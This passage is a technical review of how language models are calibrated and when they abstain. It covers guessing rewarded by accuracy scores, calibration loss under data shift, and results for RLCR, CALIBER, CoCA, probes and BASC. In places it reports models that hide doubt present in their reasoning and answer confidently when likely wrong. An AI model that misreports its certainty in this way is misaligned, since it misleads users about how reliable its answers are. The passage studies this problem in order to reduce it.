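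In *AbstentionBench*, the models' reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models do so, without making them refuse many more answerable questions. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of these effects may be different now.

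### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward it. Scoring by accuracy amounts to setting $L$ to zero, which favours guessing for the same reason as the RLVR reward. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares accuracy scoring to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess may be right but a blank answer always scores zero.

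In the later paper by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. With a penalty of $L$ per wrong answer, the scores are $0.206 - 0.768L$ for o4-mini and $0.160 - 0.208L$ for GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5-mini leads once $L$ exceeds about 0.08. When the prompt for both models specified that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

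They also tested whether scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces errors. The method generates two responses and abstains if they disagree. When the prompt didn't state a scoring rule, the method lowered the accuracy of all four large models but raised their scores when each wrong answer lost a point. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, while its score with the penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.21. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method helped at every penalty, including zero, where it chose the better of the two responses instead of abstaining.

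Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. They propose adding explicit scoring rules to existing benchmarks, because leaderboards rarely include separate tests of hallucination. Some newer evaluations do penalize errors. Anthropic's "net score" gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for everyone. EURO, by Subramani and colleagues (2026), varies a parameter for the user's attitude to risk. *UtilityBench* (2026) measures how useful models are under different penalties for errors. It points out that even generalized selective risk counts only accepted answers, so a withheld answer has no value of its own.

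One objection to the argument is that users rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a test that does may not reflect ordinary use. Scoring only three outcomes also leaves no room for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1847", which may be more useful than silence. Their experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing in released models comes from developers' attention to those scores. The drop in abstention after RLVR suggests that the training reward contributes directly to guessing.

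Better scoring also doesn't by itself improve a model's estimate of its chance of being right. The four large models in the experiment were given the rule but still answered too often at penalties of 3 and 9, because their estimates weren't accurate enough. A penalty gives developers a reason to improve those estimates, but it doesn't provide a method for doing so.

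## Why calibration degrades when the data change

Error limits and decision rules work only if confidence is as accurate in use as it was when the developer measured it. Calibration can fail even if nobody changes the model, because a calibrated score is an average over different kinds of question, and that average changes with the mix.

### The changing mix

Suppose a model's confidence score is calibrated at 0.8, so 80% of answers given that score are right. Two thirds of these answers are to questions that the model gets right 95% of the time, such as routine calculations, and the other third are to questions that it gets right half the time, such as problems with a misleading condition (2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 50% = 80%). If users start asking more hard questions and the proportions reverse, accuracy at the same confidence falls to 1/3 × 95% + 2/3 × 50% = 65%. The model is as accurate as before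 on each kind of question and gives the same scores. But if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering at a confidence of 0.8 used to gain 0.2 points on average and now loses 0.4.

In general, let $w_k(c)$ be the share of kind $k$ among the answers with confidence $c$, and let $a_k(c)$ be their accuracy. Then

$$P(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = \sum_k w_k(c)\,a_k(c).$$

With two kinds of question, changing the first kind's share from $w$ to $w'$ changes accuracy by $(w' - w)(a_1 - a_2)$, which is −1/3 × 0.45 = −0.15 in the example. The damage to calibration therefore depends on how much the mix changes and how much accuracy varies among answers with the same score. If the model had given its answers a score of 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones, changing the mix would not have affected its calibration.

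In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, a constant score of 0.5 and a score equal to each question's success rate both had an ECE near zero. If only the harder half of the questions remained, accuracy would fall to 25% and the constant score's ECE would rise to 0.25, while the success rate would stay calibrated.

### Which shifts reweighting can repair

The example is a case of covariate shift, in which the questions change but the chance of a right answer to any given question does not. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that calibrated models often fail under such shifts, for example when a diagnostic system is used on a different population of patients. Most repairs use importance weighting, which weights each old labelled answer by how common that kind of question has become.

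The weight for each kind is its share of the new questions divided by its share of the old ones. Suppose the two kinds were equally common in the calibration data, and the easy kind now makes up 20% of questions. This is enough to reverse the proportions at a confidence of 0.8. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for easy questions and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for hard ones. If the developer has 200 easy answers at this confidence, of which 190 are right, and 100 hard ones, of which 50 are right, the reweighted accuracy is

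$$\frac{0.4 \times 190 + 1.6 \times 50}{0.4 \times 200 + 1.6 \times 100} = \frac{156}{240} = 0.65.$$

The developer doesn't need labels for the new questions, only enough questions to estimate the mix. But unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives 200 here, so the 300 answers give about the same precision as 200 equally weighted ones. If a kind of question was rare in the old data, a few answers can receive most of the total weight.

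*CORA* (2026), which describes a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, uses such weights. It compares how often each app appears in recent unlabelled use and in the calibration data, and keeps the weights between a minimum and a maximum. These limits stop a few cases from dominating but leave part of a large shift uncorrected. The paper does not claim that weighting restores the original guarantee unless the method's assumptions hold.

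Reweighting can't correct for a change in how often the model is right on a given kind of question. Suppose the mix stays the same, but accuracy on the easy kind falls from 95% to 72.5%. Accuracy at a confidence of 0.8 is again 65%, but every weight equals 1, so the accuracy estimated from the old labels is still 80%. The table compares this case with three others.

| What changes | Example | Can reweighting repair it? |
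|---|---|---|
| The shares of known kinds of question | More algebra and less arithmetic | Yes, with enough old answers of each kind |
| The shares of kinds the developer can't tell apart | Harder problems within algebra | No, because weights by subject stay the same |
| A new kind appears | A language missing from the calibration data | No, because there are no old answers to weight |
| Accuracy on a given kind | Facts that have changed, or a stricter marking rule | No, because the old labels are out of date |

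### Losing calibration or losing ranking

A shift in the data can damage a model's calibration without affecting how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It can also damage the ranking while leaving calibration intact. The two-level model from the first section, which gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, illustrates both cases.

| Case | Overall accuracy | Answers at 0.9 | Accuracy at 0.9 | Accuracy at 0.5 | ECE | AUROC |
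|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 70% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.74 |
| More wrong answers | 40% | 36% | 72% | 22% | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| More answers at 0.9 | 86% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.65 |

In the second row, wrong answers become more common, but the scores of right answers and of wrong answers are distributed as before. AUROC stays the same because it compares a random right answer with a random wrong one, however many there are of each. Calibration depends on the share of answers that are wrong, so both scores are now too high. In the third row, accuracy at each score stays the same and only the number of answers at each score changes. The scores stay calibrated, but ranking gets worse because most wrong answers now have the same high score as the right ones.

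*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) links these two patterns to the direction of cause and effect in medical predictions. A prognosis predicts an outcome from its causes, so a change in the patients changes the inputs, which preserves calibration but not discrimination. A diagnosis infers a disease from its symptoms, and a change in how common the disease is has the opposite effect, preserving discrimination but not calibration.

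Question answering looks more like prognosis, since the question comes before the answer and a shift usually begins with the questions. Calibration would survive such a shift if the score reflected everything about a question that affects the model's chance of being right. Scores that give easy and hard questions the same 0.8 don't meet this condition, so they can lose calibration as well as discrimination.

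In real models, calibration and ranking do not always change together. Qwen3-8B ranked its answers about equally well on GSM8K and WebQuestions, despite a far higher ECE on WebQuestions. Wang and colleagues found that CalibSFT alone raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80 on mathematics, the only subject in its training data. On general questions, it lowered ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The lower overall confidence carried over to the new subjects, but the improvement in ranking did not.

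### Confidence that barely responds to difficulty

A model could avoid much of the loss of calibration from a changing mix of questions by lowering its confidence on the harder ones. Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR does this only weakly. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath (51.8%) than on MATH-500 (90.8%), but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, which was 7.5% on MATH-500 and 23.1% on MinervaMath. These figures imply an average confidence of about 84% on MATH-500, where the model was underconfident by about 7 points, and about 74% on the harder MinervaMath, where it was overconfident by about 22. No fixed adjustment can correct both, because subtracting 22 points from every score would fix the average on MinervaMath but leave the model underconfident by about 29 points on MATH-500.

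The small number of confidence values helps to explain this. On the mathematics benchmarks, the RLCR model gave one of its three most common values to an average of 68% of its answers. With so few values in regular use, it gives the same value to questions of very different difficulty, as with the 0.8 in the example.

Starting from CalibSFT made confidence more responsive. The ECEs for that version imply that average confidence fell by at least 22 points between the same two datasets, while accuracy fell by 38 points. The correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96 across the eight mathematics benchmarks, and from 0.51 to 0.73 across eight general benchmarks. A high correlation means that confidence tends to be lower on harder datasets, but it can still be too high there.

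### Accuracy tracking and consistency tracking

Training a model to predict its own accuracy should make its confidence respond to difficulty, at least on questions like those it was trained on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn from such training. They used ten small open models, which answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. The five datasets were the medical dataset MedMCQA and four-option and ten-option versions of both MMLU-Pro and a set of arithmetic problems that the researchers generated.

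The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They added a probe and a small set of trainable weights to each model, and trained them to predict this accuracy before the model answered. The test questions in each dataset came from categories that were not in the training questions. On the test questions, the models' verbalized confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, and the probe's confidence after training had a correlation of 0.73. These two measures differ in format as well as training, since the models wrote their verbalized confidence as a number and the later confidence was the probe's output.

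The trained confidence could be following either of two things. One is accuracy. The other is output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option. For $M$ options with probabilities $p$, it is

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j.$$

Output consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others has an output consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Repeated confident mistakes make it possible to separate consistency from accuracy.

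If confidence follows consistency, a plot of confidence against accuracy is U-shaped, because confidence is high both when the model is reliably right and when it is reliably wrong. Yax and colleagues found this shape for Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA, where confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence never fell below the 25% expected from guessing, although accuracy often did. On four-option arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

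The comparison across all the models uses confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency. A positive difference means that confidence tracks accuracy more closely than it tracks consistency. The table gives the averages, first for a probe at the end of the network and then for one in the middle.

| Trained on | Tested on | Probe at the end | Probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
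| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | New topics from the same dataset | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Arithmetic | A new category of arithmetic, same dataset | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions are to the training data. The arithmetic test category, easy multiplication, is similar to the addition, subtraction and harder multiplication in the training set. The test topics in the other datasets, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, are further from the training topics. In the tests across datasets, models trained on the other subjects tracked consistency on arithmetic too, which rules out the simpler explanation that models always track accuracy on arithmetic.

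They also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training data, using a separate model that turns text into vectors to compute the average distance in meaning to the 100 nearest training questions. The further a question was from the training data, the closer the confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. The closest questions are probably mostly arithmetic, which weakens this test because distance is hard to separate from subject.

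Changes during training give better evidence. Early on, confidence began to follow consistency on both training and test questions. With more training on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on the test topics it still followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The models had learned how well they did on particular questions, and this knowledge didn't extend to new topics.

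A probe at the end of the network might track consistency only because the information that determines the option probabilities is already present there. If so, moving the probe to the middle should have weakened consistency tracking. But consistency tracking remained, and the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

Basing confidence on consistency makes sense when a model has no other sign of whether it is right. Under squared error, its best prediction is then the average accuracy of training questions with the same consistency, but that average depends on the mix of training questions. If highly consistent answers are right 90% of the time in the training data and 60% of the time in a new subject, confidence will be 30 percentage points too high there. Yax and colleagues report correlations rather than calibration errors, so their results show which signal transfers but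 don't measure how much calibration is lost.

The models Yax and colleagues tested also gave their confidence before answering, and did no reasoning. A reasoning model that rates a finished answer can use signs of a mistake in its working, such as a failed check, so its confidence may track accuracy on a wider range of questions. Yax and colleagues propose testing reasoning tasks and larger models next.

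### When consistent answers are wrong

Like output consistency, self-consistency, $S$, is misleading when a model is consistently wrong. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes BASC's scores misleading too. The resulting error is the consistency gap, $E[Z - S \mid C]$, which BASC's guarantee does not control.

The gap depends on whether a model's errors are scattered or repeated. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability $q$, and gives each possible answer $a$ with probability $p_a$. A random response is right with probability $q$, and its expected self-consistency is $\sum_a p_a^2$. The average gap for the question is therefore

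$$q - \sum_a p_a^2.$$

If the model is right in 10% of runs and the other runs are split evenly among nine wrong answers, the gap is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so low agreement correctly indicates low accuracy. If it gives the same wrong answer in the other 90% of runs, the gap is 0.1 − 0.82 = −0.72.

A model's repeated errors can stay hidden until the mix of questions changes. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90% of runs on familiar questions, and the same wrong answer in 90% of runs on questions that involve a common misconception. If each question has only one right and one wrong answer, the more frequent answer has a self-consistency of 0.9 and the other has 0.1.

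| Share of misconception questions | Accuracy at $S = 0.9$ | Accuracy at $S = 0.1$ | Pairs of runs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 82% |

When misconception questions make up 10% of the data, self-consistency is perfectly calibrated. When they make up 50%, answers given with 0.9 confidence are correct only half the time, a gap of −0.4, and confidence is no better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Agreement is the same in both cases, so a developer who monitors only agreement can't detect the change.

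*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied such repeated mistakes, which it calls self-consistent errors. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors, or more. All four types of error detection it tested detected them poorly. Larger models may therefore be more accurate overall while a growing share of their remaining errors looks certain. Different models often made different self-consistent errors, and adding evidence from a second model's hidden states improved detection. This agrees with Yax and colleagues' suggestion that a model may have no internal sign that distinguishes a firmly held false belief from a true one.

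### Whether the link to correctness is stable

Li, Su and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, they suggest that the link between confidence and correctness may be fairly stable across settings. They studied confidence in single tokens to improve how a model chooses its next token. At each step through a set of reference texts, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any token and the rank it gave to the actual next token. They then estimated how often the token at each rank was correct at each level of confidence. One of their methods, Calibrated-TopK, uses these estimates to restrict the model's choice to ranks that were correct often enough.

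The main evidence for stability is a test on GSM8K. Li and colleagues made the estimates once from GSM8K's own training questions and once from a general collection of instructions and answers. They had seven models answer each test question 32 times and took the most common answer. Accuracy differed by at most 0.9 percentage points between the two sources. Models of different sizes also had similar curves of accuracy against confidence, though larger models had more of their steps at high confidence. In creative writing, correctness declined with confidence in roughly the same way, although 6% of steps were in the lowest confidence band, compared with 0.17% for the general instructions and none for GSM8K. In these cases, the mix of confidence levels changed much more than the curve.

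Li and colleagues call this a hypothesis rather than a causal claim, and the link was noisier on a set of programming tasks. The GSM8K test is also lenient, because Calibrated-TopK uses the estimates only to decide how many ranks to allow. A curve could be wrong by several points without changing the model's choices much. Similar curves for different model sizes on one dataset also don't show that a single model's curve stays the same across datasets.

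Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token, but whether a final answer is right depends on facts and chains of steps that may be reliable in one subject and not in another. The evidence is against a stable link between confidence in an answer and its accuracy. Qwen3-8B's average written confidence was above 0.9 on both GSM8K and WebQuestions, although it got most WebQuestions answers wrong, so no single curve from written confidence to accuracy could fit both. Zollo and colleagues also found that correcting token probabilities with pairs of answers from one mathematics dataset made calibration worse on another, which suggests that the link between token probability and agreement between answers changes even within a subject.

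## How much calibration and selective accuracy survive a shift

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured this loss before reasoning models existed. They considered a system that gets some questions that resemble its training data and some that don't, where the developer has to set one threshold for all of them.

### Abstaining on a mixture of old and new questions

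They trained the small language model BERT on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are phrases in a Wikipedia passage. They then tested it on 4,000 other SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, such as TriviaQA and a set of questions about news articles. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

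The simplest confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its answer. Among answers with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD, but only 45% if it came from another dataset.

As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues trained a second, much smaller model, called a calibrator, to predict whether an answer was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Half of its training data came from SQuAD and half from a third dataset, which was never the test dataset. The table averages the results over all 20 combinations of third dataset and test dataset.

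| Confidence score | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.205 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 0.193 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 0.185 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 0.096 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator helped most when the test mixed SQuAD questions with questions from the new dataset. When all the questions came from either dataset alone, it barely improved on the raw probability. The raw probabilities ranked answers fairly well within each dataset but weren't comparable between datasets.

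Suppose, for example, that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 95% of the time on familiar questions and 60% on new ones, while answers with a score of 0.6 are right 80% and 45% of the time. All four groups are the same size. Within each kind of question, answers with the higher score are more accurate. But if the system releases the half of the answers that score 0.8, only 77.5% of them are right. If it instead released all the familiar answers and none of the new ones, 87.5% would be right.

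Reasoning models have the same problem. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR on mathematics had an average confidence of about 76% on NQOpen, a set of short factual questions, and nearly the same on MinervaMath. However, it got only 23% of the NQOpen questions right, compared with 52% on MinervaMath. If users asked both kinds of question, a single confidence threshold would probably release the factual answers about as often as the mathematical ones.

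### Recalibration carried to another dataset

Zollo and colleagues tested BASC under three kinds of shift. For languages, they split PolyMath's eight languages into two groups in four different ways (Romance and non-Romance, for example), then calibrated on each group and tested on the other. For mathematics, they calibrated on GSM8K and tested on PolyMath, then the reverse. For question answering, they used all six ordered pairs of SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The table compares the ECEs for the mathematics and question-answering shifts with the earlier results, where the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset.

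| Score | Mathematics: same dataset | Mathematics: other dataset | Question answering: same dataset | Question answering: other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 |
| BASC-TP | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| BASC-L, two samples | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Self-consistency, 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

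Token probability, verbalized confidence and self-consistency use no calibration data, so changing the calibration dataset can't affect them. Their ECEs differ by at most 0.003 between the two tests. This suggests that both tests covered the same models, and that the much larger changes for BASC come from the shift.

On mathematics, BASC-TP's error tripled, rising above that of the raw token probabilities it was meant to correct. BASC-L's error doubled, leaving it only slightly better than token probability. Their Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.126 and 0.127. On question answering, BASC-L kept about three quarters of its improvement over token probability, and BASC-TP kept just over half.

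The difference between mathematics and question answering probably depends on how wrong the raw scores were. Recalibration mainly corrects the overall level of confidence, so a model calibrated on one dataset keeps that dataset's level when tested on another. The nine models averaged 91% accuracy on GSM8K and 78% on PolyMath. This 13-point difference is larger than the 10-point error in the raw scores, so a correction from one mathematics dataset can easily increase the error on another. On question answering, the raw scores were off by 29 points, and a correction from any of the three datasets moved them in the right direction.

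The language shift was milder. BASC-L had an ECE of 0.076 and BASC-TP 0.081, compared with 0.135 for token probability.

### Trained confidence on new subjects

Training a model to report its confidence might generalize better than fitting a correction afterwards. Three groups trained models on one subject and tested them on others. Damani and colleagues tested RLCR models on five or six datasets outside the training subject. Wang and colleagues tested models trained on mathematics on eight general datasets, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension. *CALIBER* tested models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, also trained on mathematics, on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

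*CALIBER* has the model state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Training compares the first number with the share of the model's attempts that succeed, and the second with whether the particular answer is correct. The results below use the second number. In each group of rows, "untrained" means the model before training on correctness or confidence.

| Model | ECE: training subject | ECE: new subjects | AUROC: training subject | AUROC: new subjects |
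|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| RLCR on mathematics, after a warm-up | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| RLCR on mathematics | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR, on mathematics | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
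| 7B model, untrained | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| CALIBER on mathematics | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 30B model, untrained | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| CALIBER on mathematics | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Every trained model's ECE at least doubled on new subjects, but it was still between a third and two thirds of the untrained model's. Damani and colleagues say the remaining error is often high in absolute terms.

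AUROC should also be compared with the untrained model's, because correct and incorrect answers are easier to tell apart on some datasets than on others. Before training, Qwen3-8B's AUROC was already 6 points lower on the general datasets. Training raised AUROC by 10 to 22 points on the training subject and by 4 to 15 points on new subjects. With CalibSFT followed by RLCR, the AUROC gain was 14 points on mathematics and 6 on the new subjects, but ECE fell slightly more on the new subjects.

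Much of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from lowering confidence overall, which helps whenever the new questions are hard but can hurt when they are easy. On DROP, where Qwen3-8B was right about 80% of the time, CalibSFT alone raised the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.333.

RLCR trained on HotpotQA kept nearly all of its gain in ranking. Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of its training questions, so the model had practice with both sufficient and insufficient evidence. This may have helped, but its AUROC was also lower to start with, so it had less room to fall. The RLCR model that had a warm-up on mathematics had better calibration but lower accuracy. On new subjects it was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model and 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up.

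### What the averages hide

An average over several datasets can hide very poor calibration on one of them. The table shows the results on each dataset for the models trained with CALIBER, along with the Brier score each model would get if it gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on that dataset. Setting this constant requires labels from the new data, but the comparison shows whether the individual confidence scores add anything to knowing the overall accuracy.

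| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Brier of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| 7B | GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B | Mathematics | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| 30B | GPQA | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
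| 30B | TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

On TriviaQA, both models ranked answers at least as well as on mathematics, and their confidence scores were clearly better than the constant. On SimpleQA, they answered about one question in 20 correctly but were much more confident than that, and the constant had a far better Brier score. Their ranking was still well above chance, so the confidence scores could help someone decide which answers to discard first.

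Better calibration also did not come with better ranking in the model that Wang and colleagues trained with CalibSFT and then RLCR. Its ECE was 0.11 on HotpotQA and 0.32 on PopQA, but its AUROC was 0.59 on HotpotQA and 0.77 on PopQA. Its confidence scores would therefore be more useful on HotpotQA for estimating how many answers were right, but more useful on PopQA for deciding which answers to withhold.

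The prediction rejection ratio is the share of a perfect ranking's improvement over a random one that a model achieves. Calculated from Wang and colleagues' excess AURC figures, the ratio for the model trained with RLCR alone was about 70% on mathematics and about 37% on the general datasets. When CalibSFT preceded RLCR, it was about 77% and 45%. Abstention therefore lost roughly half of its benefit on the general datasets but was still useful.

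### Good results at home can mislead

The clearest failure reported in *CALIBER* was a simplified version of CoCA, which makes the model state its confidence before answering. On mathematics, the 30B model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023, almost the best of any method, but an AUROC of 0.508. It behaved much like the flat model, which gives every answer the same confidence.

On the shifted tests, the model's accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of 80% on GPQA, 80% on TriviaQA and 81% on SimpleQA, assuming it was overconfident throughout. It was right on only 5% of SimpleQA questions. It had apparently learned to report a confidence close to its accuracy on mathematics (83%) whatever the test.

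A control experiment in *CALIBER* also shows that good calibration on mathematics can hide poor calibration on other subjects. The experiment swapped the two training targets, so that the confidence stated before reasoning had to match the correctness of one answer, and the confidence stated afterwards had to match the average success rate. For the 7B model, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.024 against the original's 0.028. But its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.529 against the original's 0.296, and it was also worse on GPQA and TriviaQA. The paper suggests that estimating a question's difficulty before reasoning makes a model more sensitive to unfamiliar subjects, but doesn't test this directly.

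*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with CoCA itself. The full method uses the confidence reward to update only the tokens that state the confidence, and the correctness reward to update only the answer. Applying both rewards to the whole response instead hardly changed AUROC on mathematics (0.74 against 0.73), but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.52 on programming problems. The simplified version in *CALIBER* also left out this separation, which may be one reason it did so much worse than the original.

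### Probes and external assessors

Li, Wu and colleagues also tested two predictors that they trained separately from the answering model. One was a probe on the model's hidden states. The other was an assessor, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that predicts from the question's text whether the answering model will be correct. Both learned from a fixed set of mathematics questions on which the researchers had marked the answering model's answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

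| Method | ECE: mathematics | ECE: code | ECE: factual questions | AUROC: mathematics | AUROC: code | AUROC: factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Assessor | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| CoCA | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The probe was extremely underconfident on code, with an ECE of 0.71. The model solved 77% of the programming problems, so the ECE could be that high only if the probe gave most of the model's answers a very low score. An average score of about 6% would fit both the ECE and the probe's Brier score of 0.68. A threshold of 0.5 chosen on mathematics would have rejected nearly every program, although most of them worked.

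Both predictors ranked mathematics questions better than CoCA did, but their AUROC fell by about 20 points or more on the other subjects, while CoCA's barely fell. However, the probe was better calibrated than CoCA on factual questions, and for the 3B model CoCA's AUROC fell from 0.88 on mathematics to 0.67 on code.

Damani and colleagues got similar results. The AUROC of their 7B classifier, which read both the question and the finished response, fell from 0.78 on mathematics to 0.55 on new subjects, and that of a linear probe fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that a predictor trained on fixed labels learns superficial patterns, such as which problems look difficult. Damani and colleagues propose that a model trained to produce both the answer and the confidence can use the same internal information for both, and that its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy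 improves during training.

The written analysis explains only a small part of RLCR's advantage on new subjects, as it did on the training subject. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA raised its ECE on new subjects from 0.21 to 0.26, while adding an analysis to the RLVR model lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

BASC-L also uses a probe, yet it held up better than BASC-TP. It faced a smaller shift, since its calibration and test data were both mathematics or both question answering. Its probe also uses the finished answer, whereas the one Li, Wu and colleagues tested uses only the question. Confidence estimates based on hidden states may therefore work well across similar datasets but poorly across subjects.

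### Repairs and what they require

A developer's options for handling a shift depend mostly on the data available from the new source. The table gives the measured effect of four repairs.

| Repair | Data or computation needed | Main assumption | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the answering model on new data | 2,000 labelled questions from the new dataset | Later questions resemble them | AURC fell from 0.205 to 0.164 |
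| Train a calibrator on a third dataset | 2,000 labelled questions from that dataset, and as many from the old one | The third dataset resembles the new one | AURC fell from 0.205 to 0.185 |
| Fit BASC-L again on new questions | 400 unlabelled questions and 800 responses | Agreement tracks correctness on the new data | ECE fell from 0.095 to 0.046 on mathematics, and from 0.157 to 0.119 on question answering |
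| Measure agreement for every answer | 100 extra responses per answer | The same | ECE was 0.035 on mathematics and 0.141 on question answering |

The first two rows come from Kamath and colleagues, who found that the best use of labels depends on their source. With labels from the new dataset, retraining the answering model and using its raw probabilities worked better than training a calibrator (0.164 against 0.179). With labels from a third dataset, the calibrator worked better (0.185 against 0.196). Similarity between datasets also mattered, since TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web page snippets, helped each other, while no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

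The calibrator's features also mattered. Removing passage length lowered its coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage length differs greatly between the datasets, so it helps the calibrator detect questions from an unfamiliar source. Questions for a reasoning model often have no passage, so a developer would have to find other features for this.

A small number of labels can correct the overall level of confidence. On WebQuestions, the model trained with CalibSFT and RLCR was right 25% of the time and had an ECE of 0.36. With 100 labelled answers, a developer could estimate this accuracy with a standard error of about 4 points, which is precise enough to remove most of the calibration error by lowering all the scores. This would not improve how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, and a guarantee on the error rate needs both good ranking and more labels.

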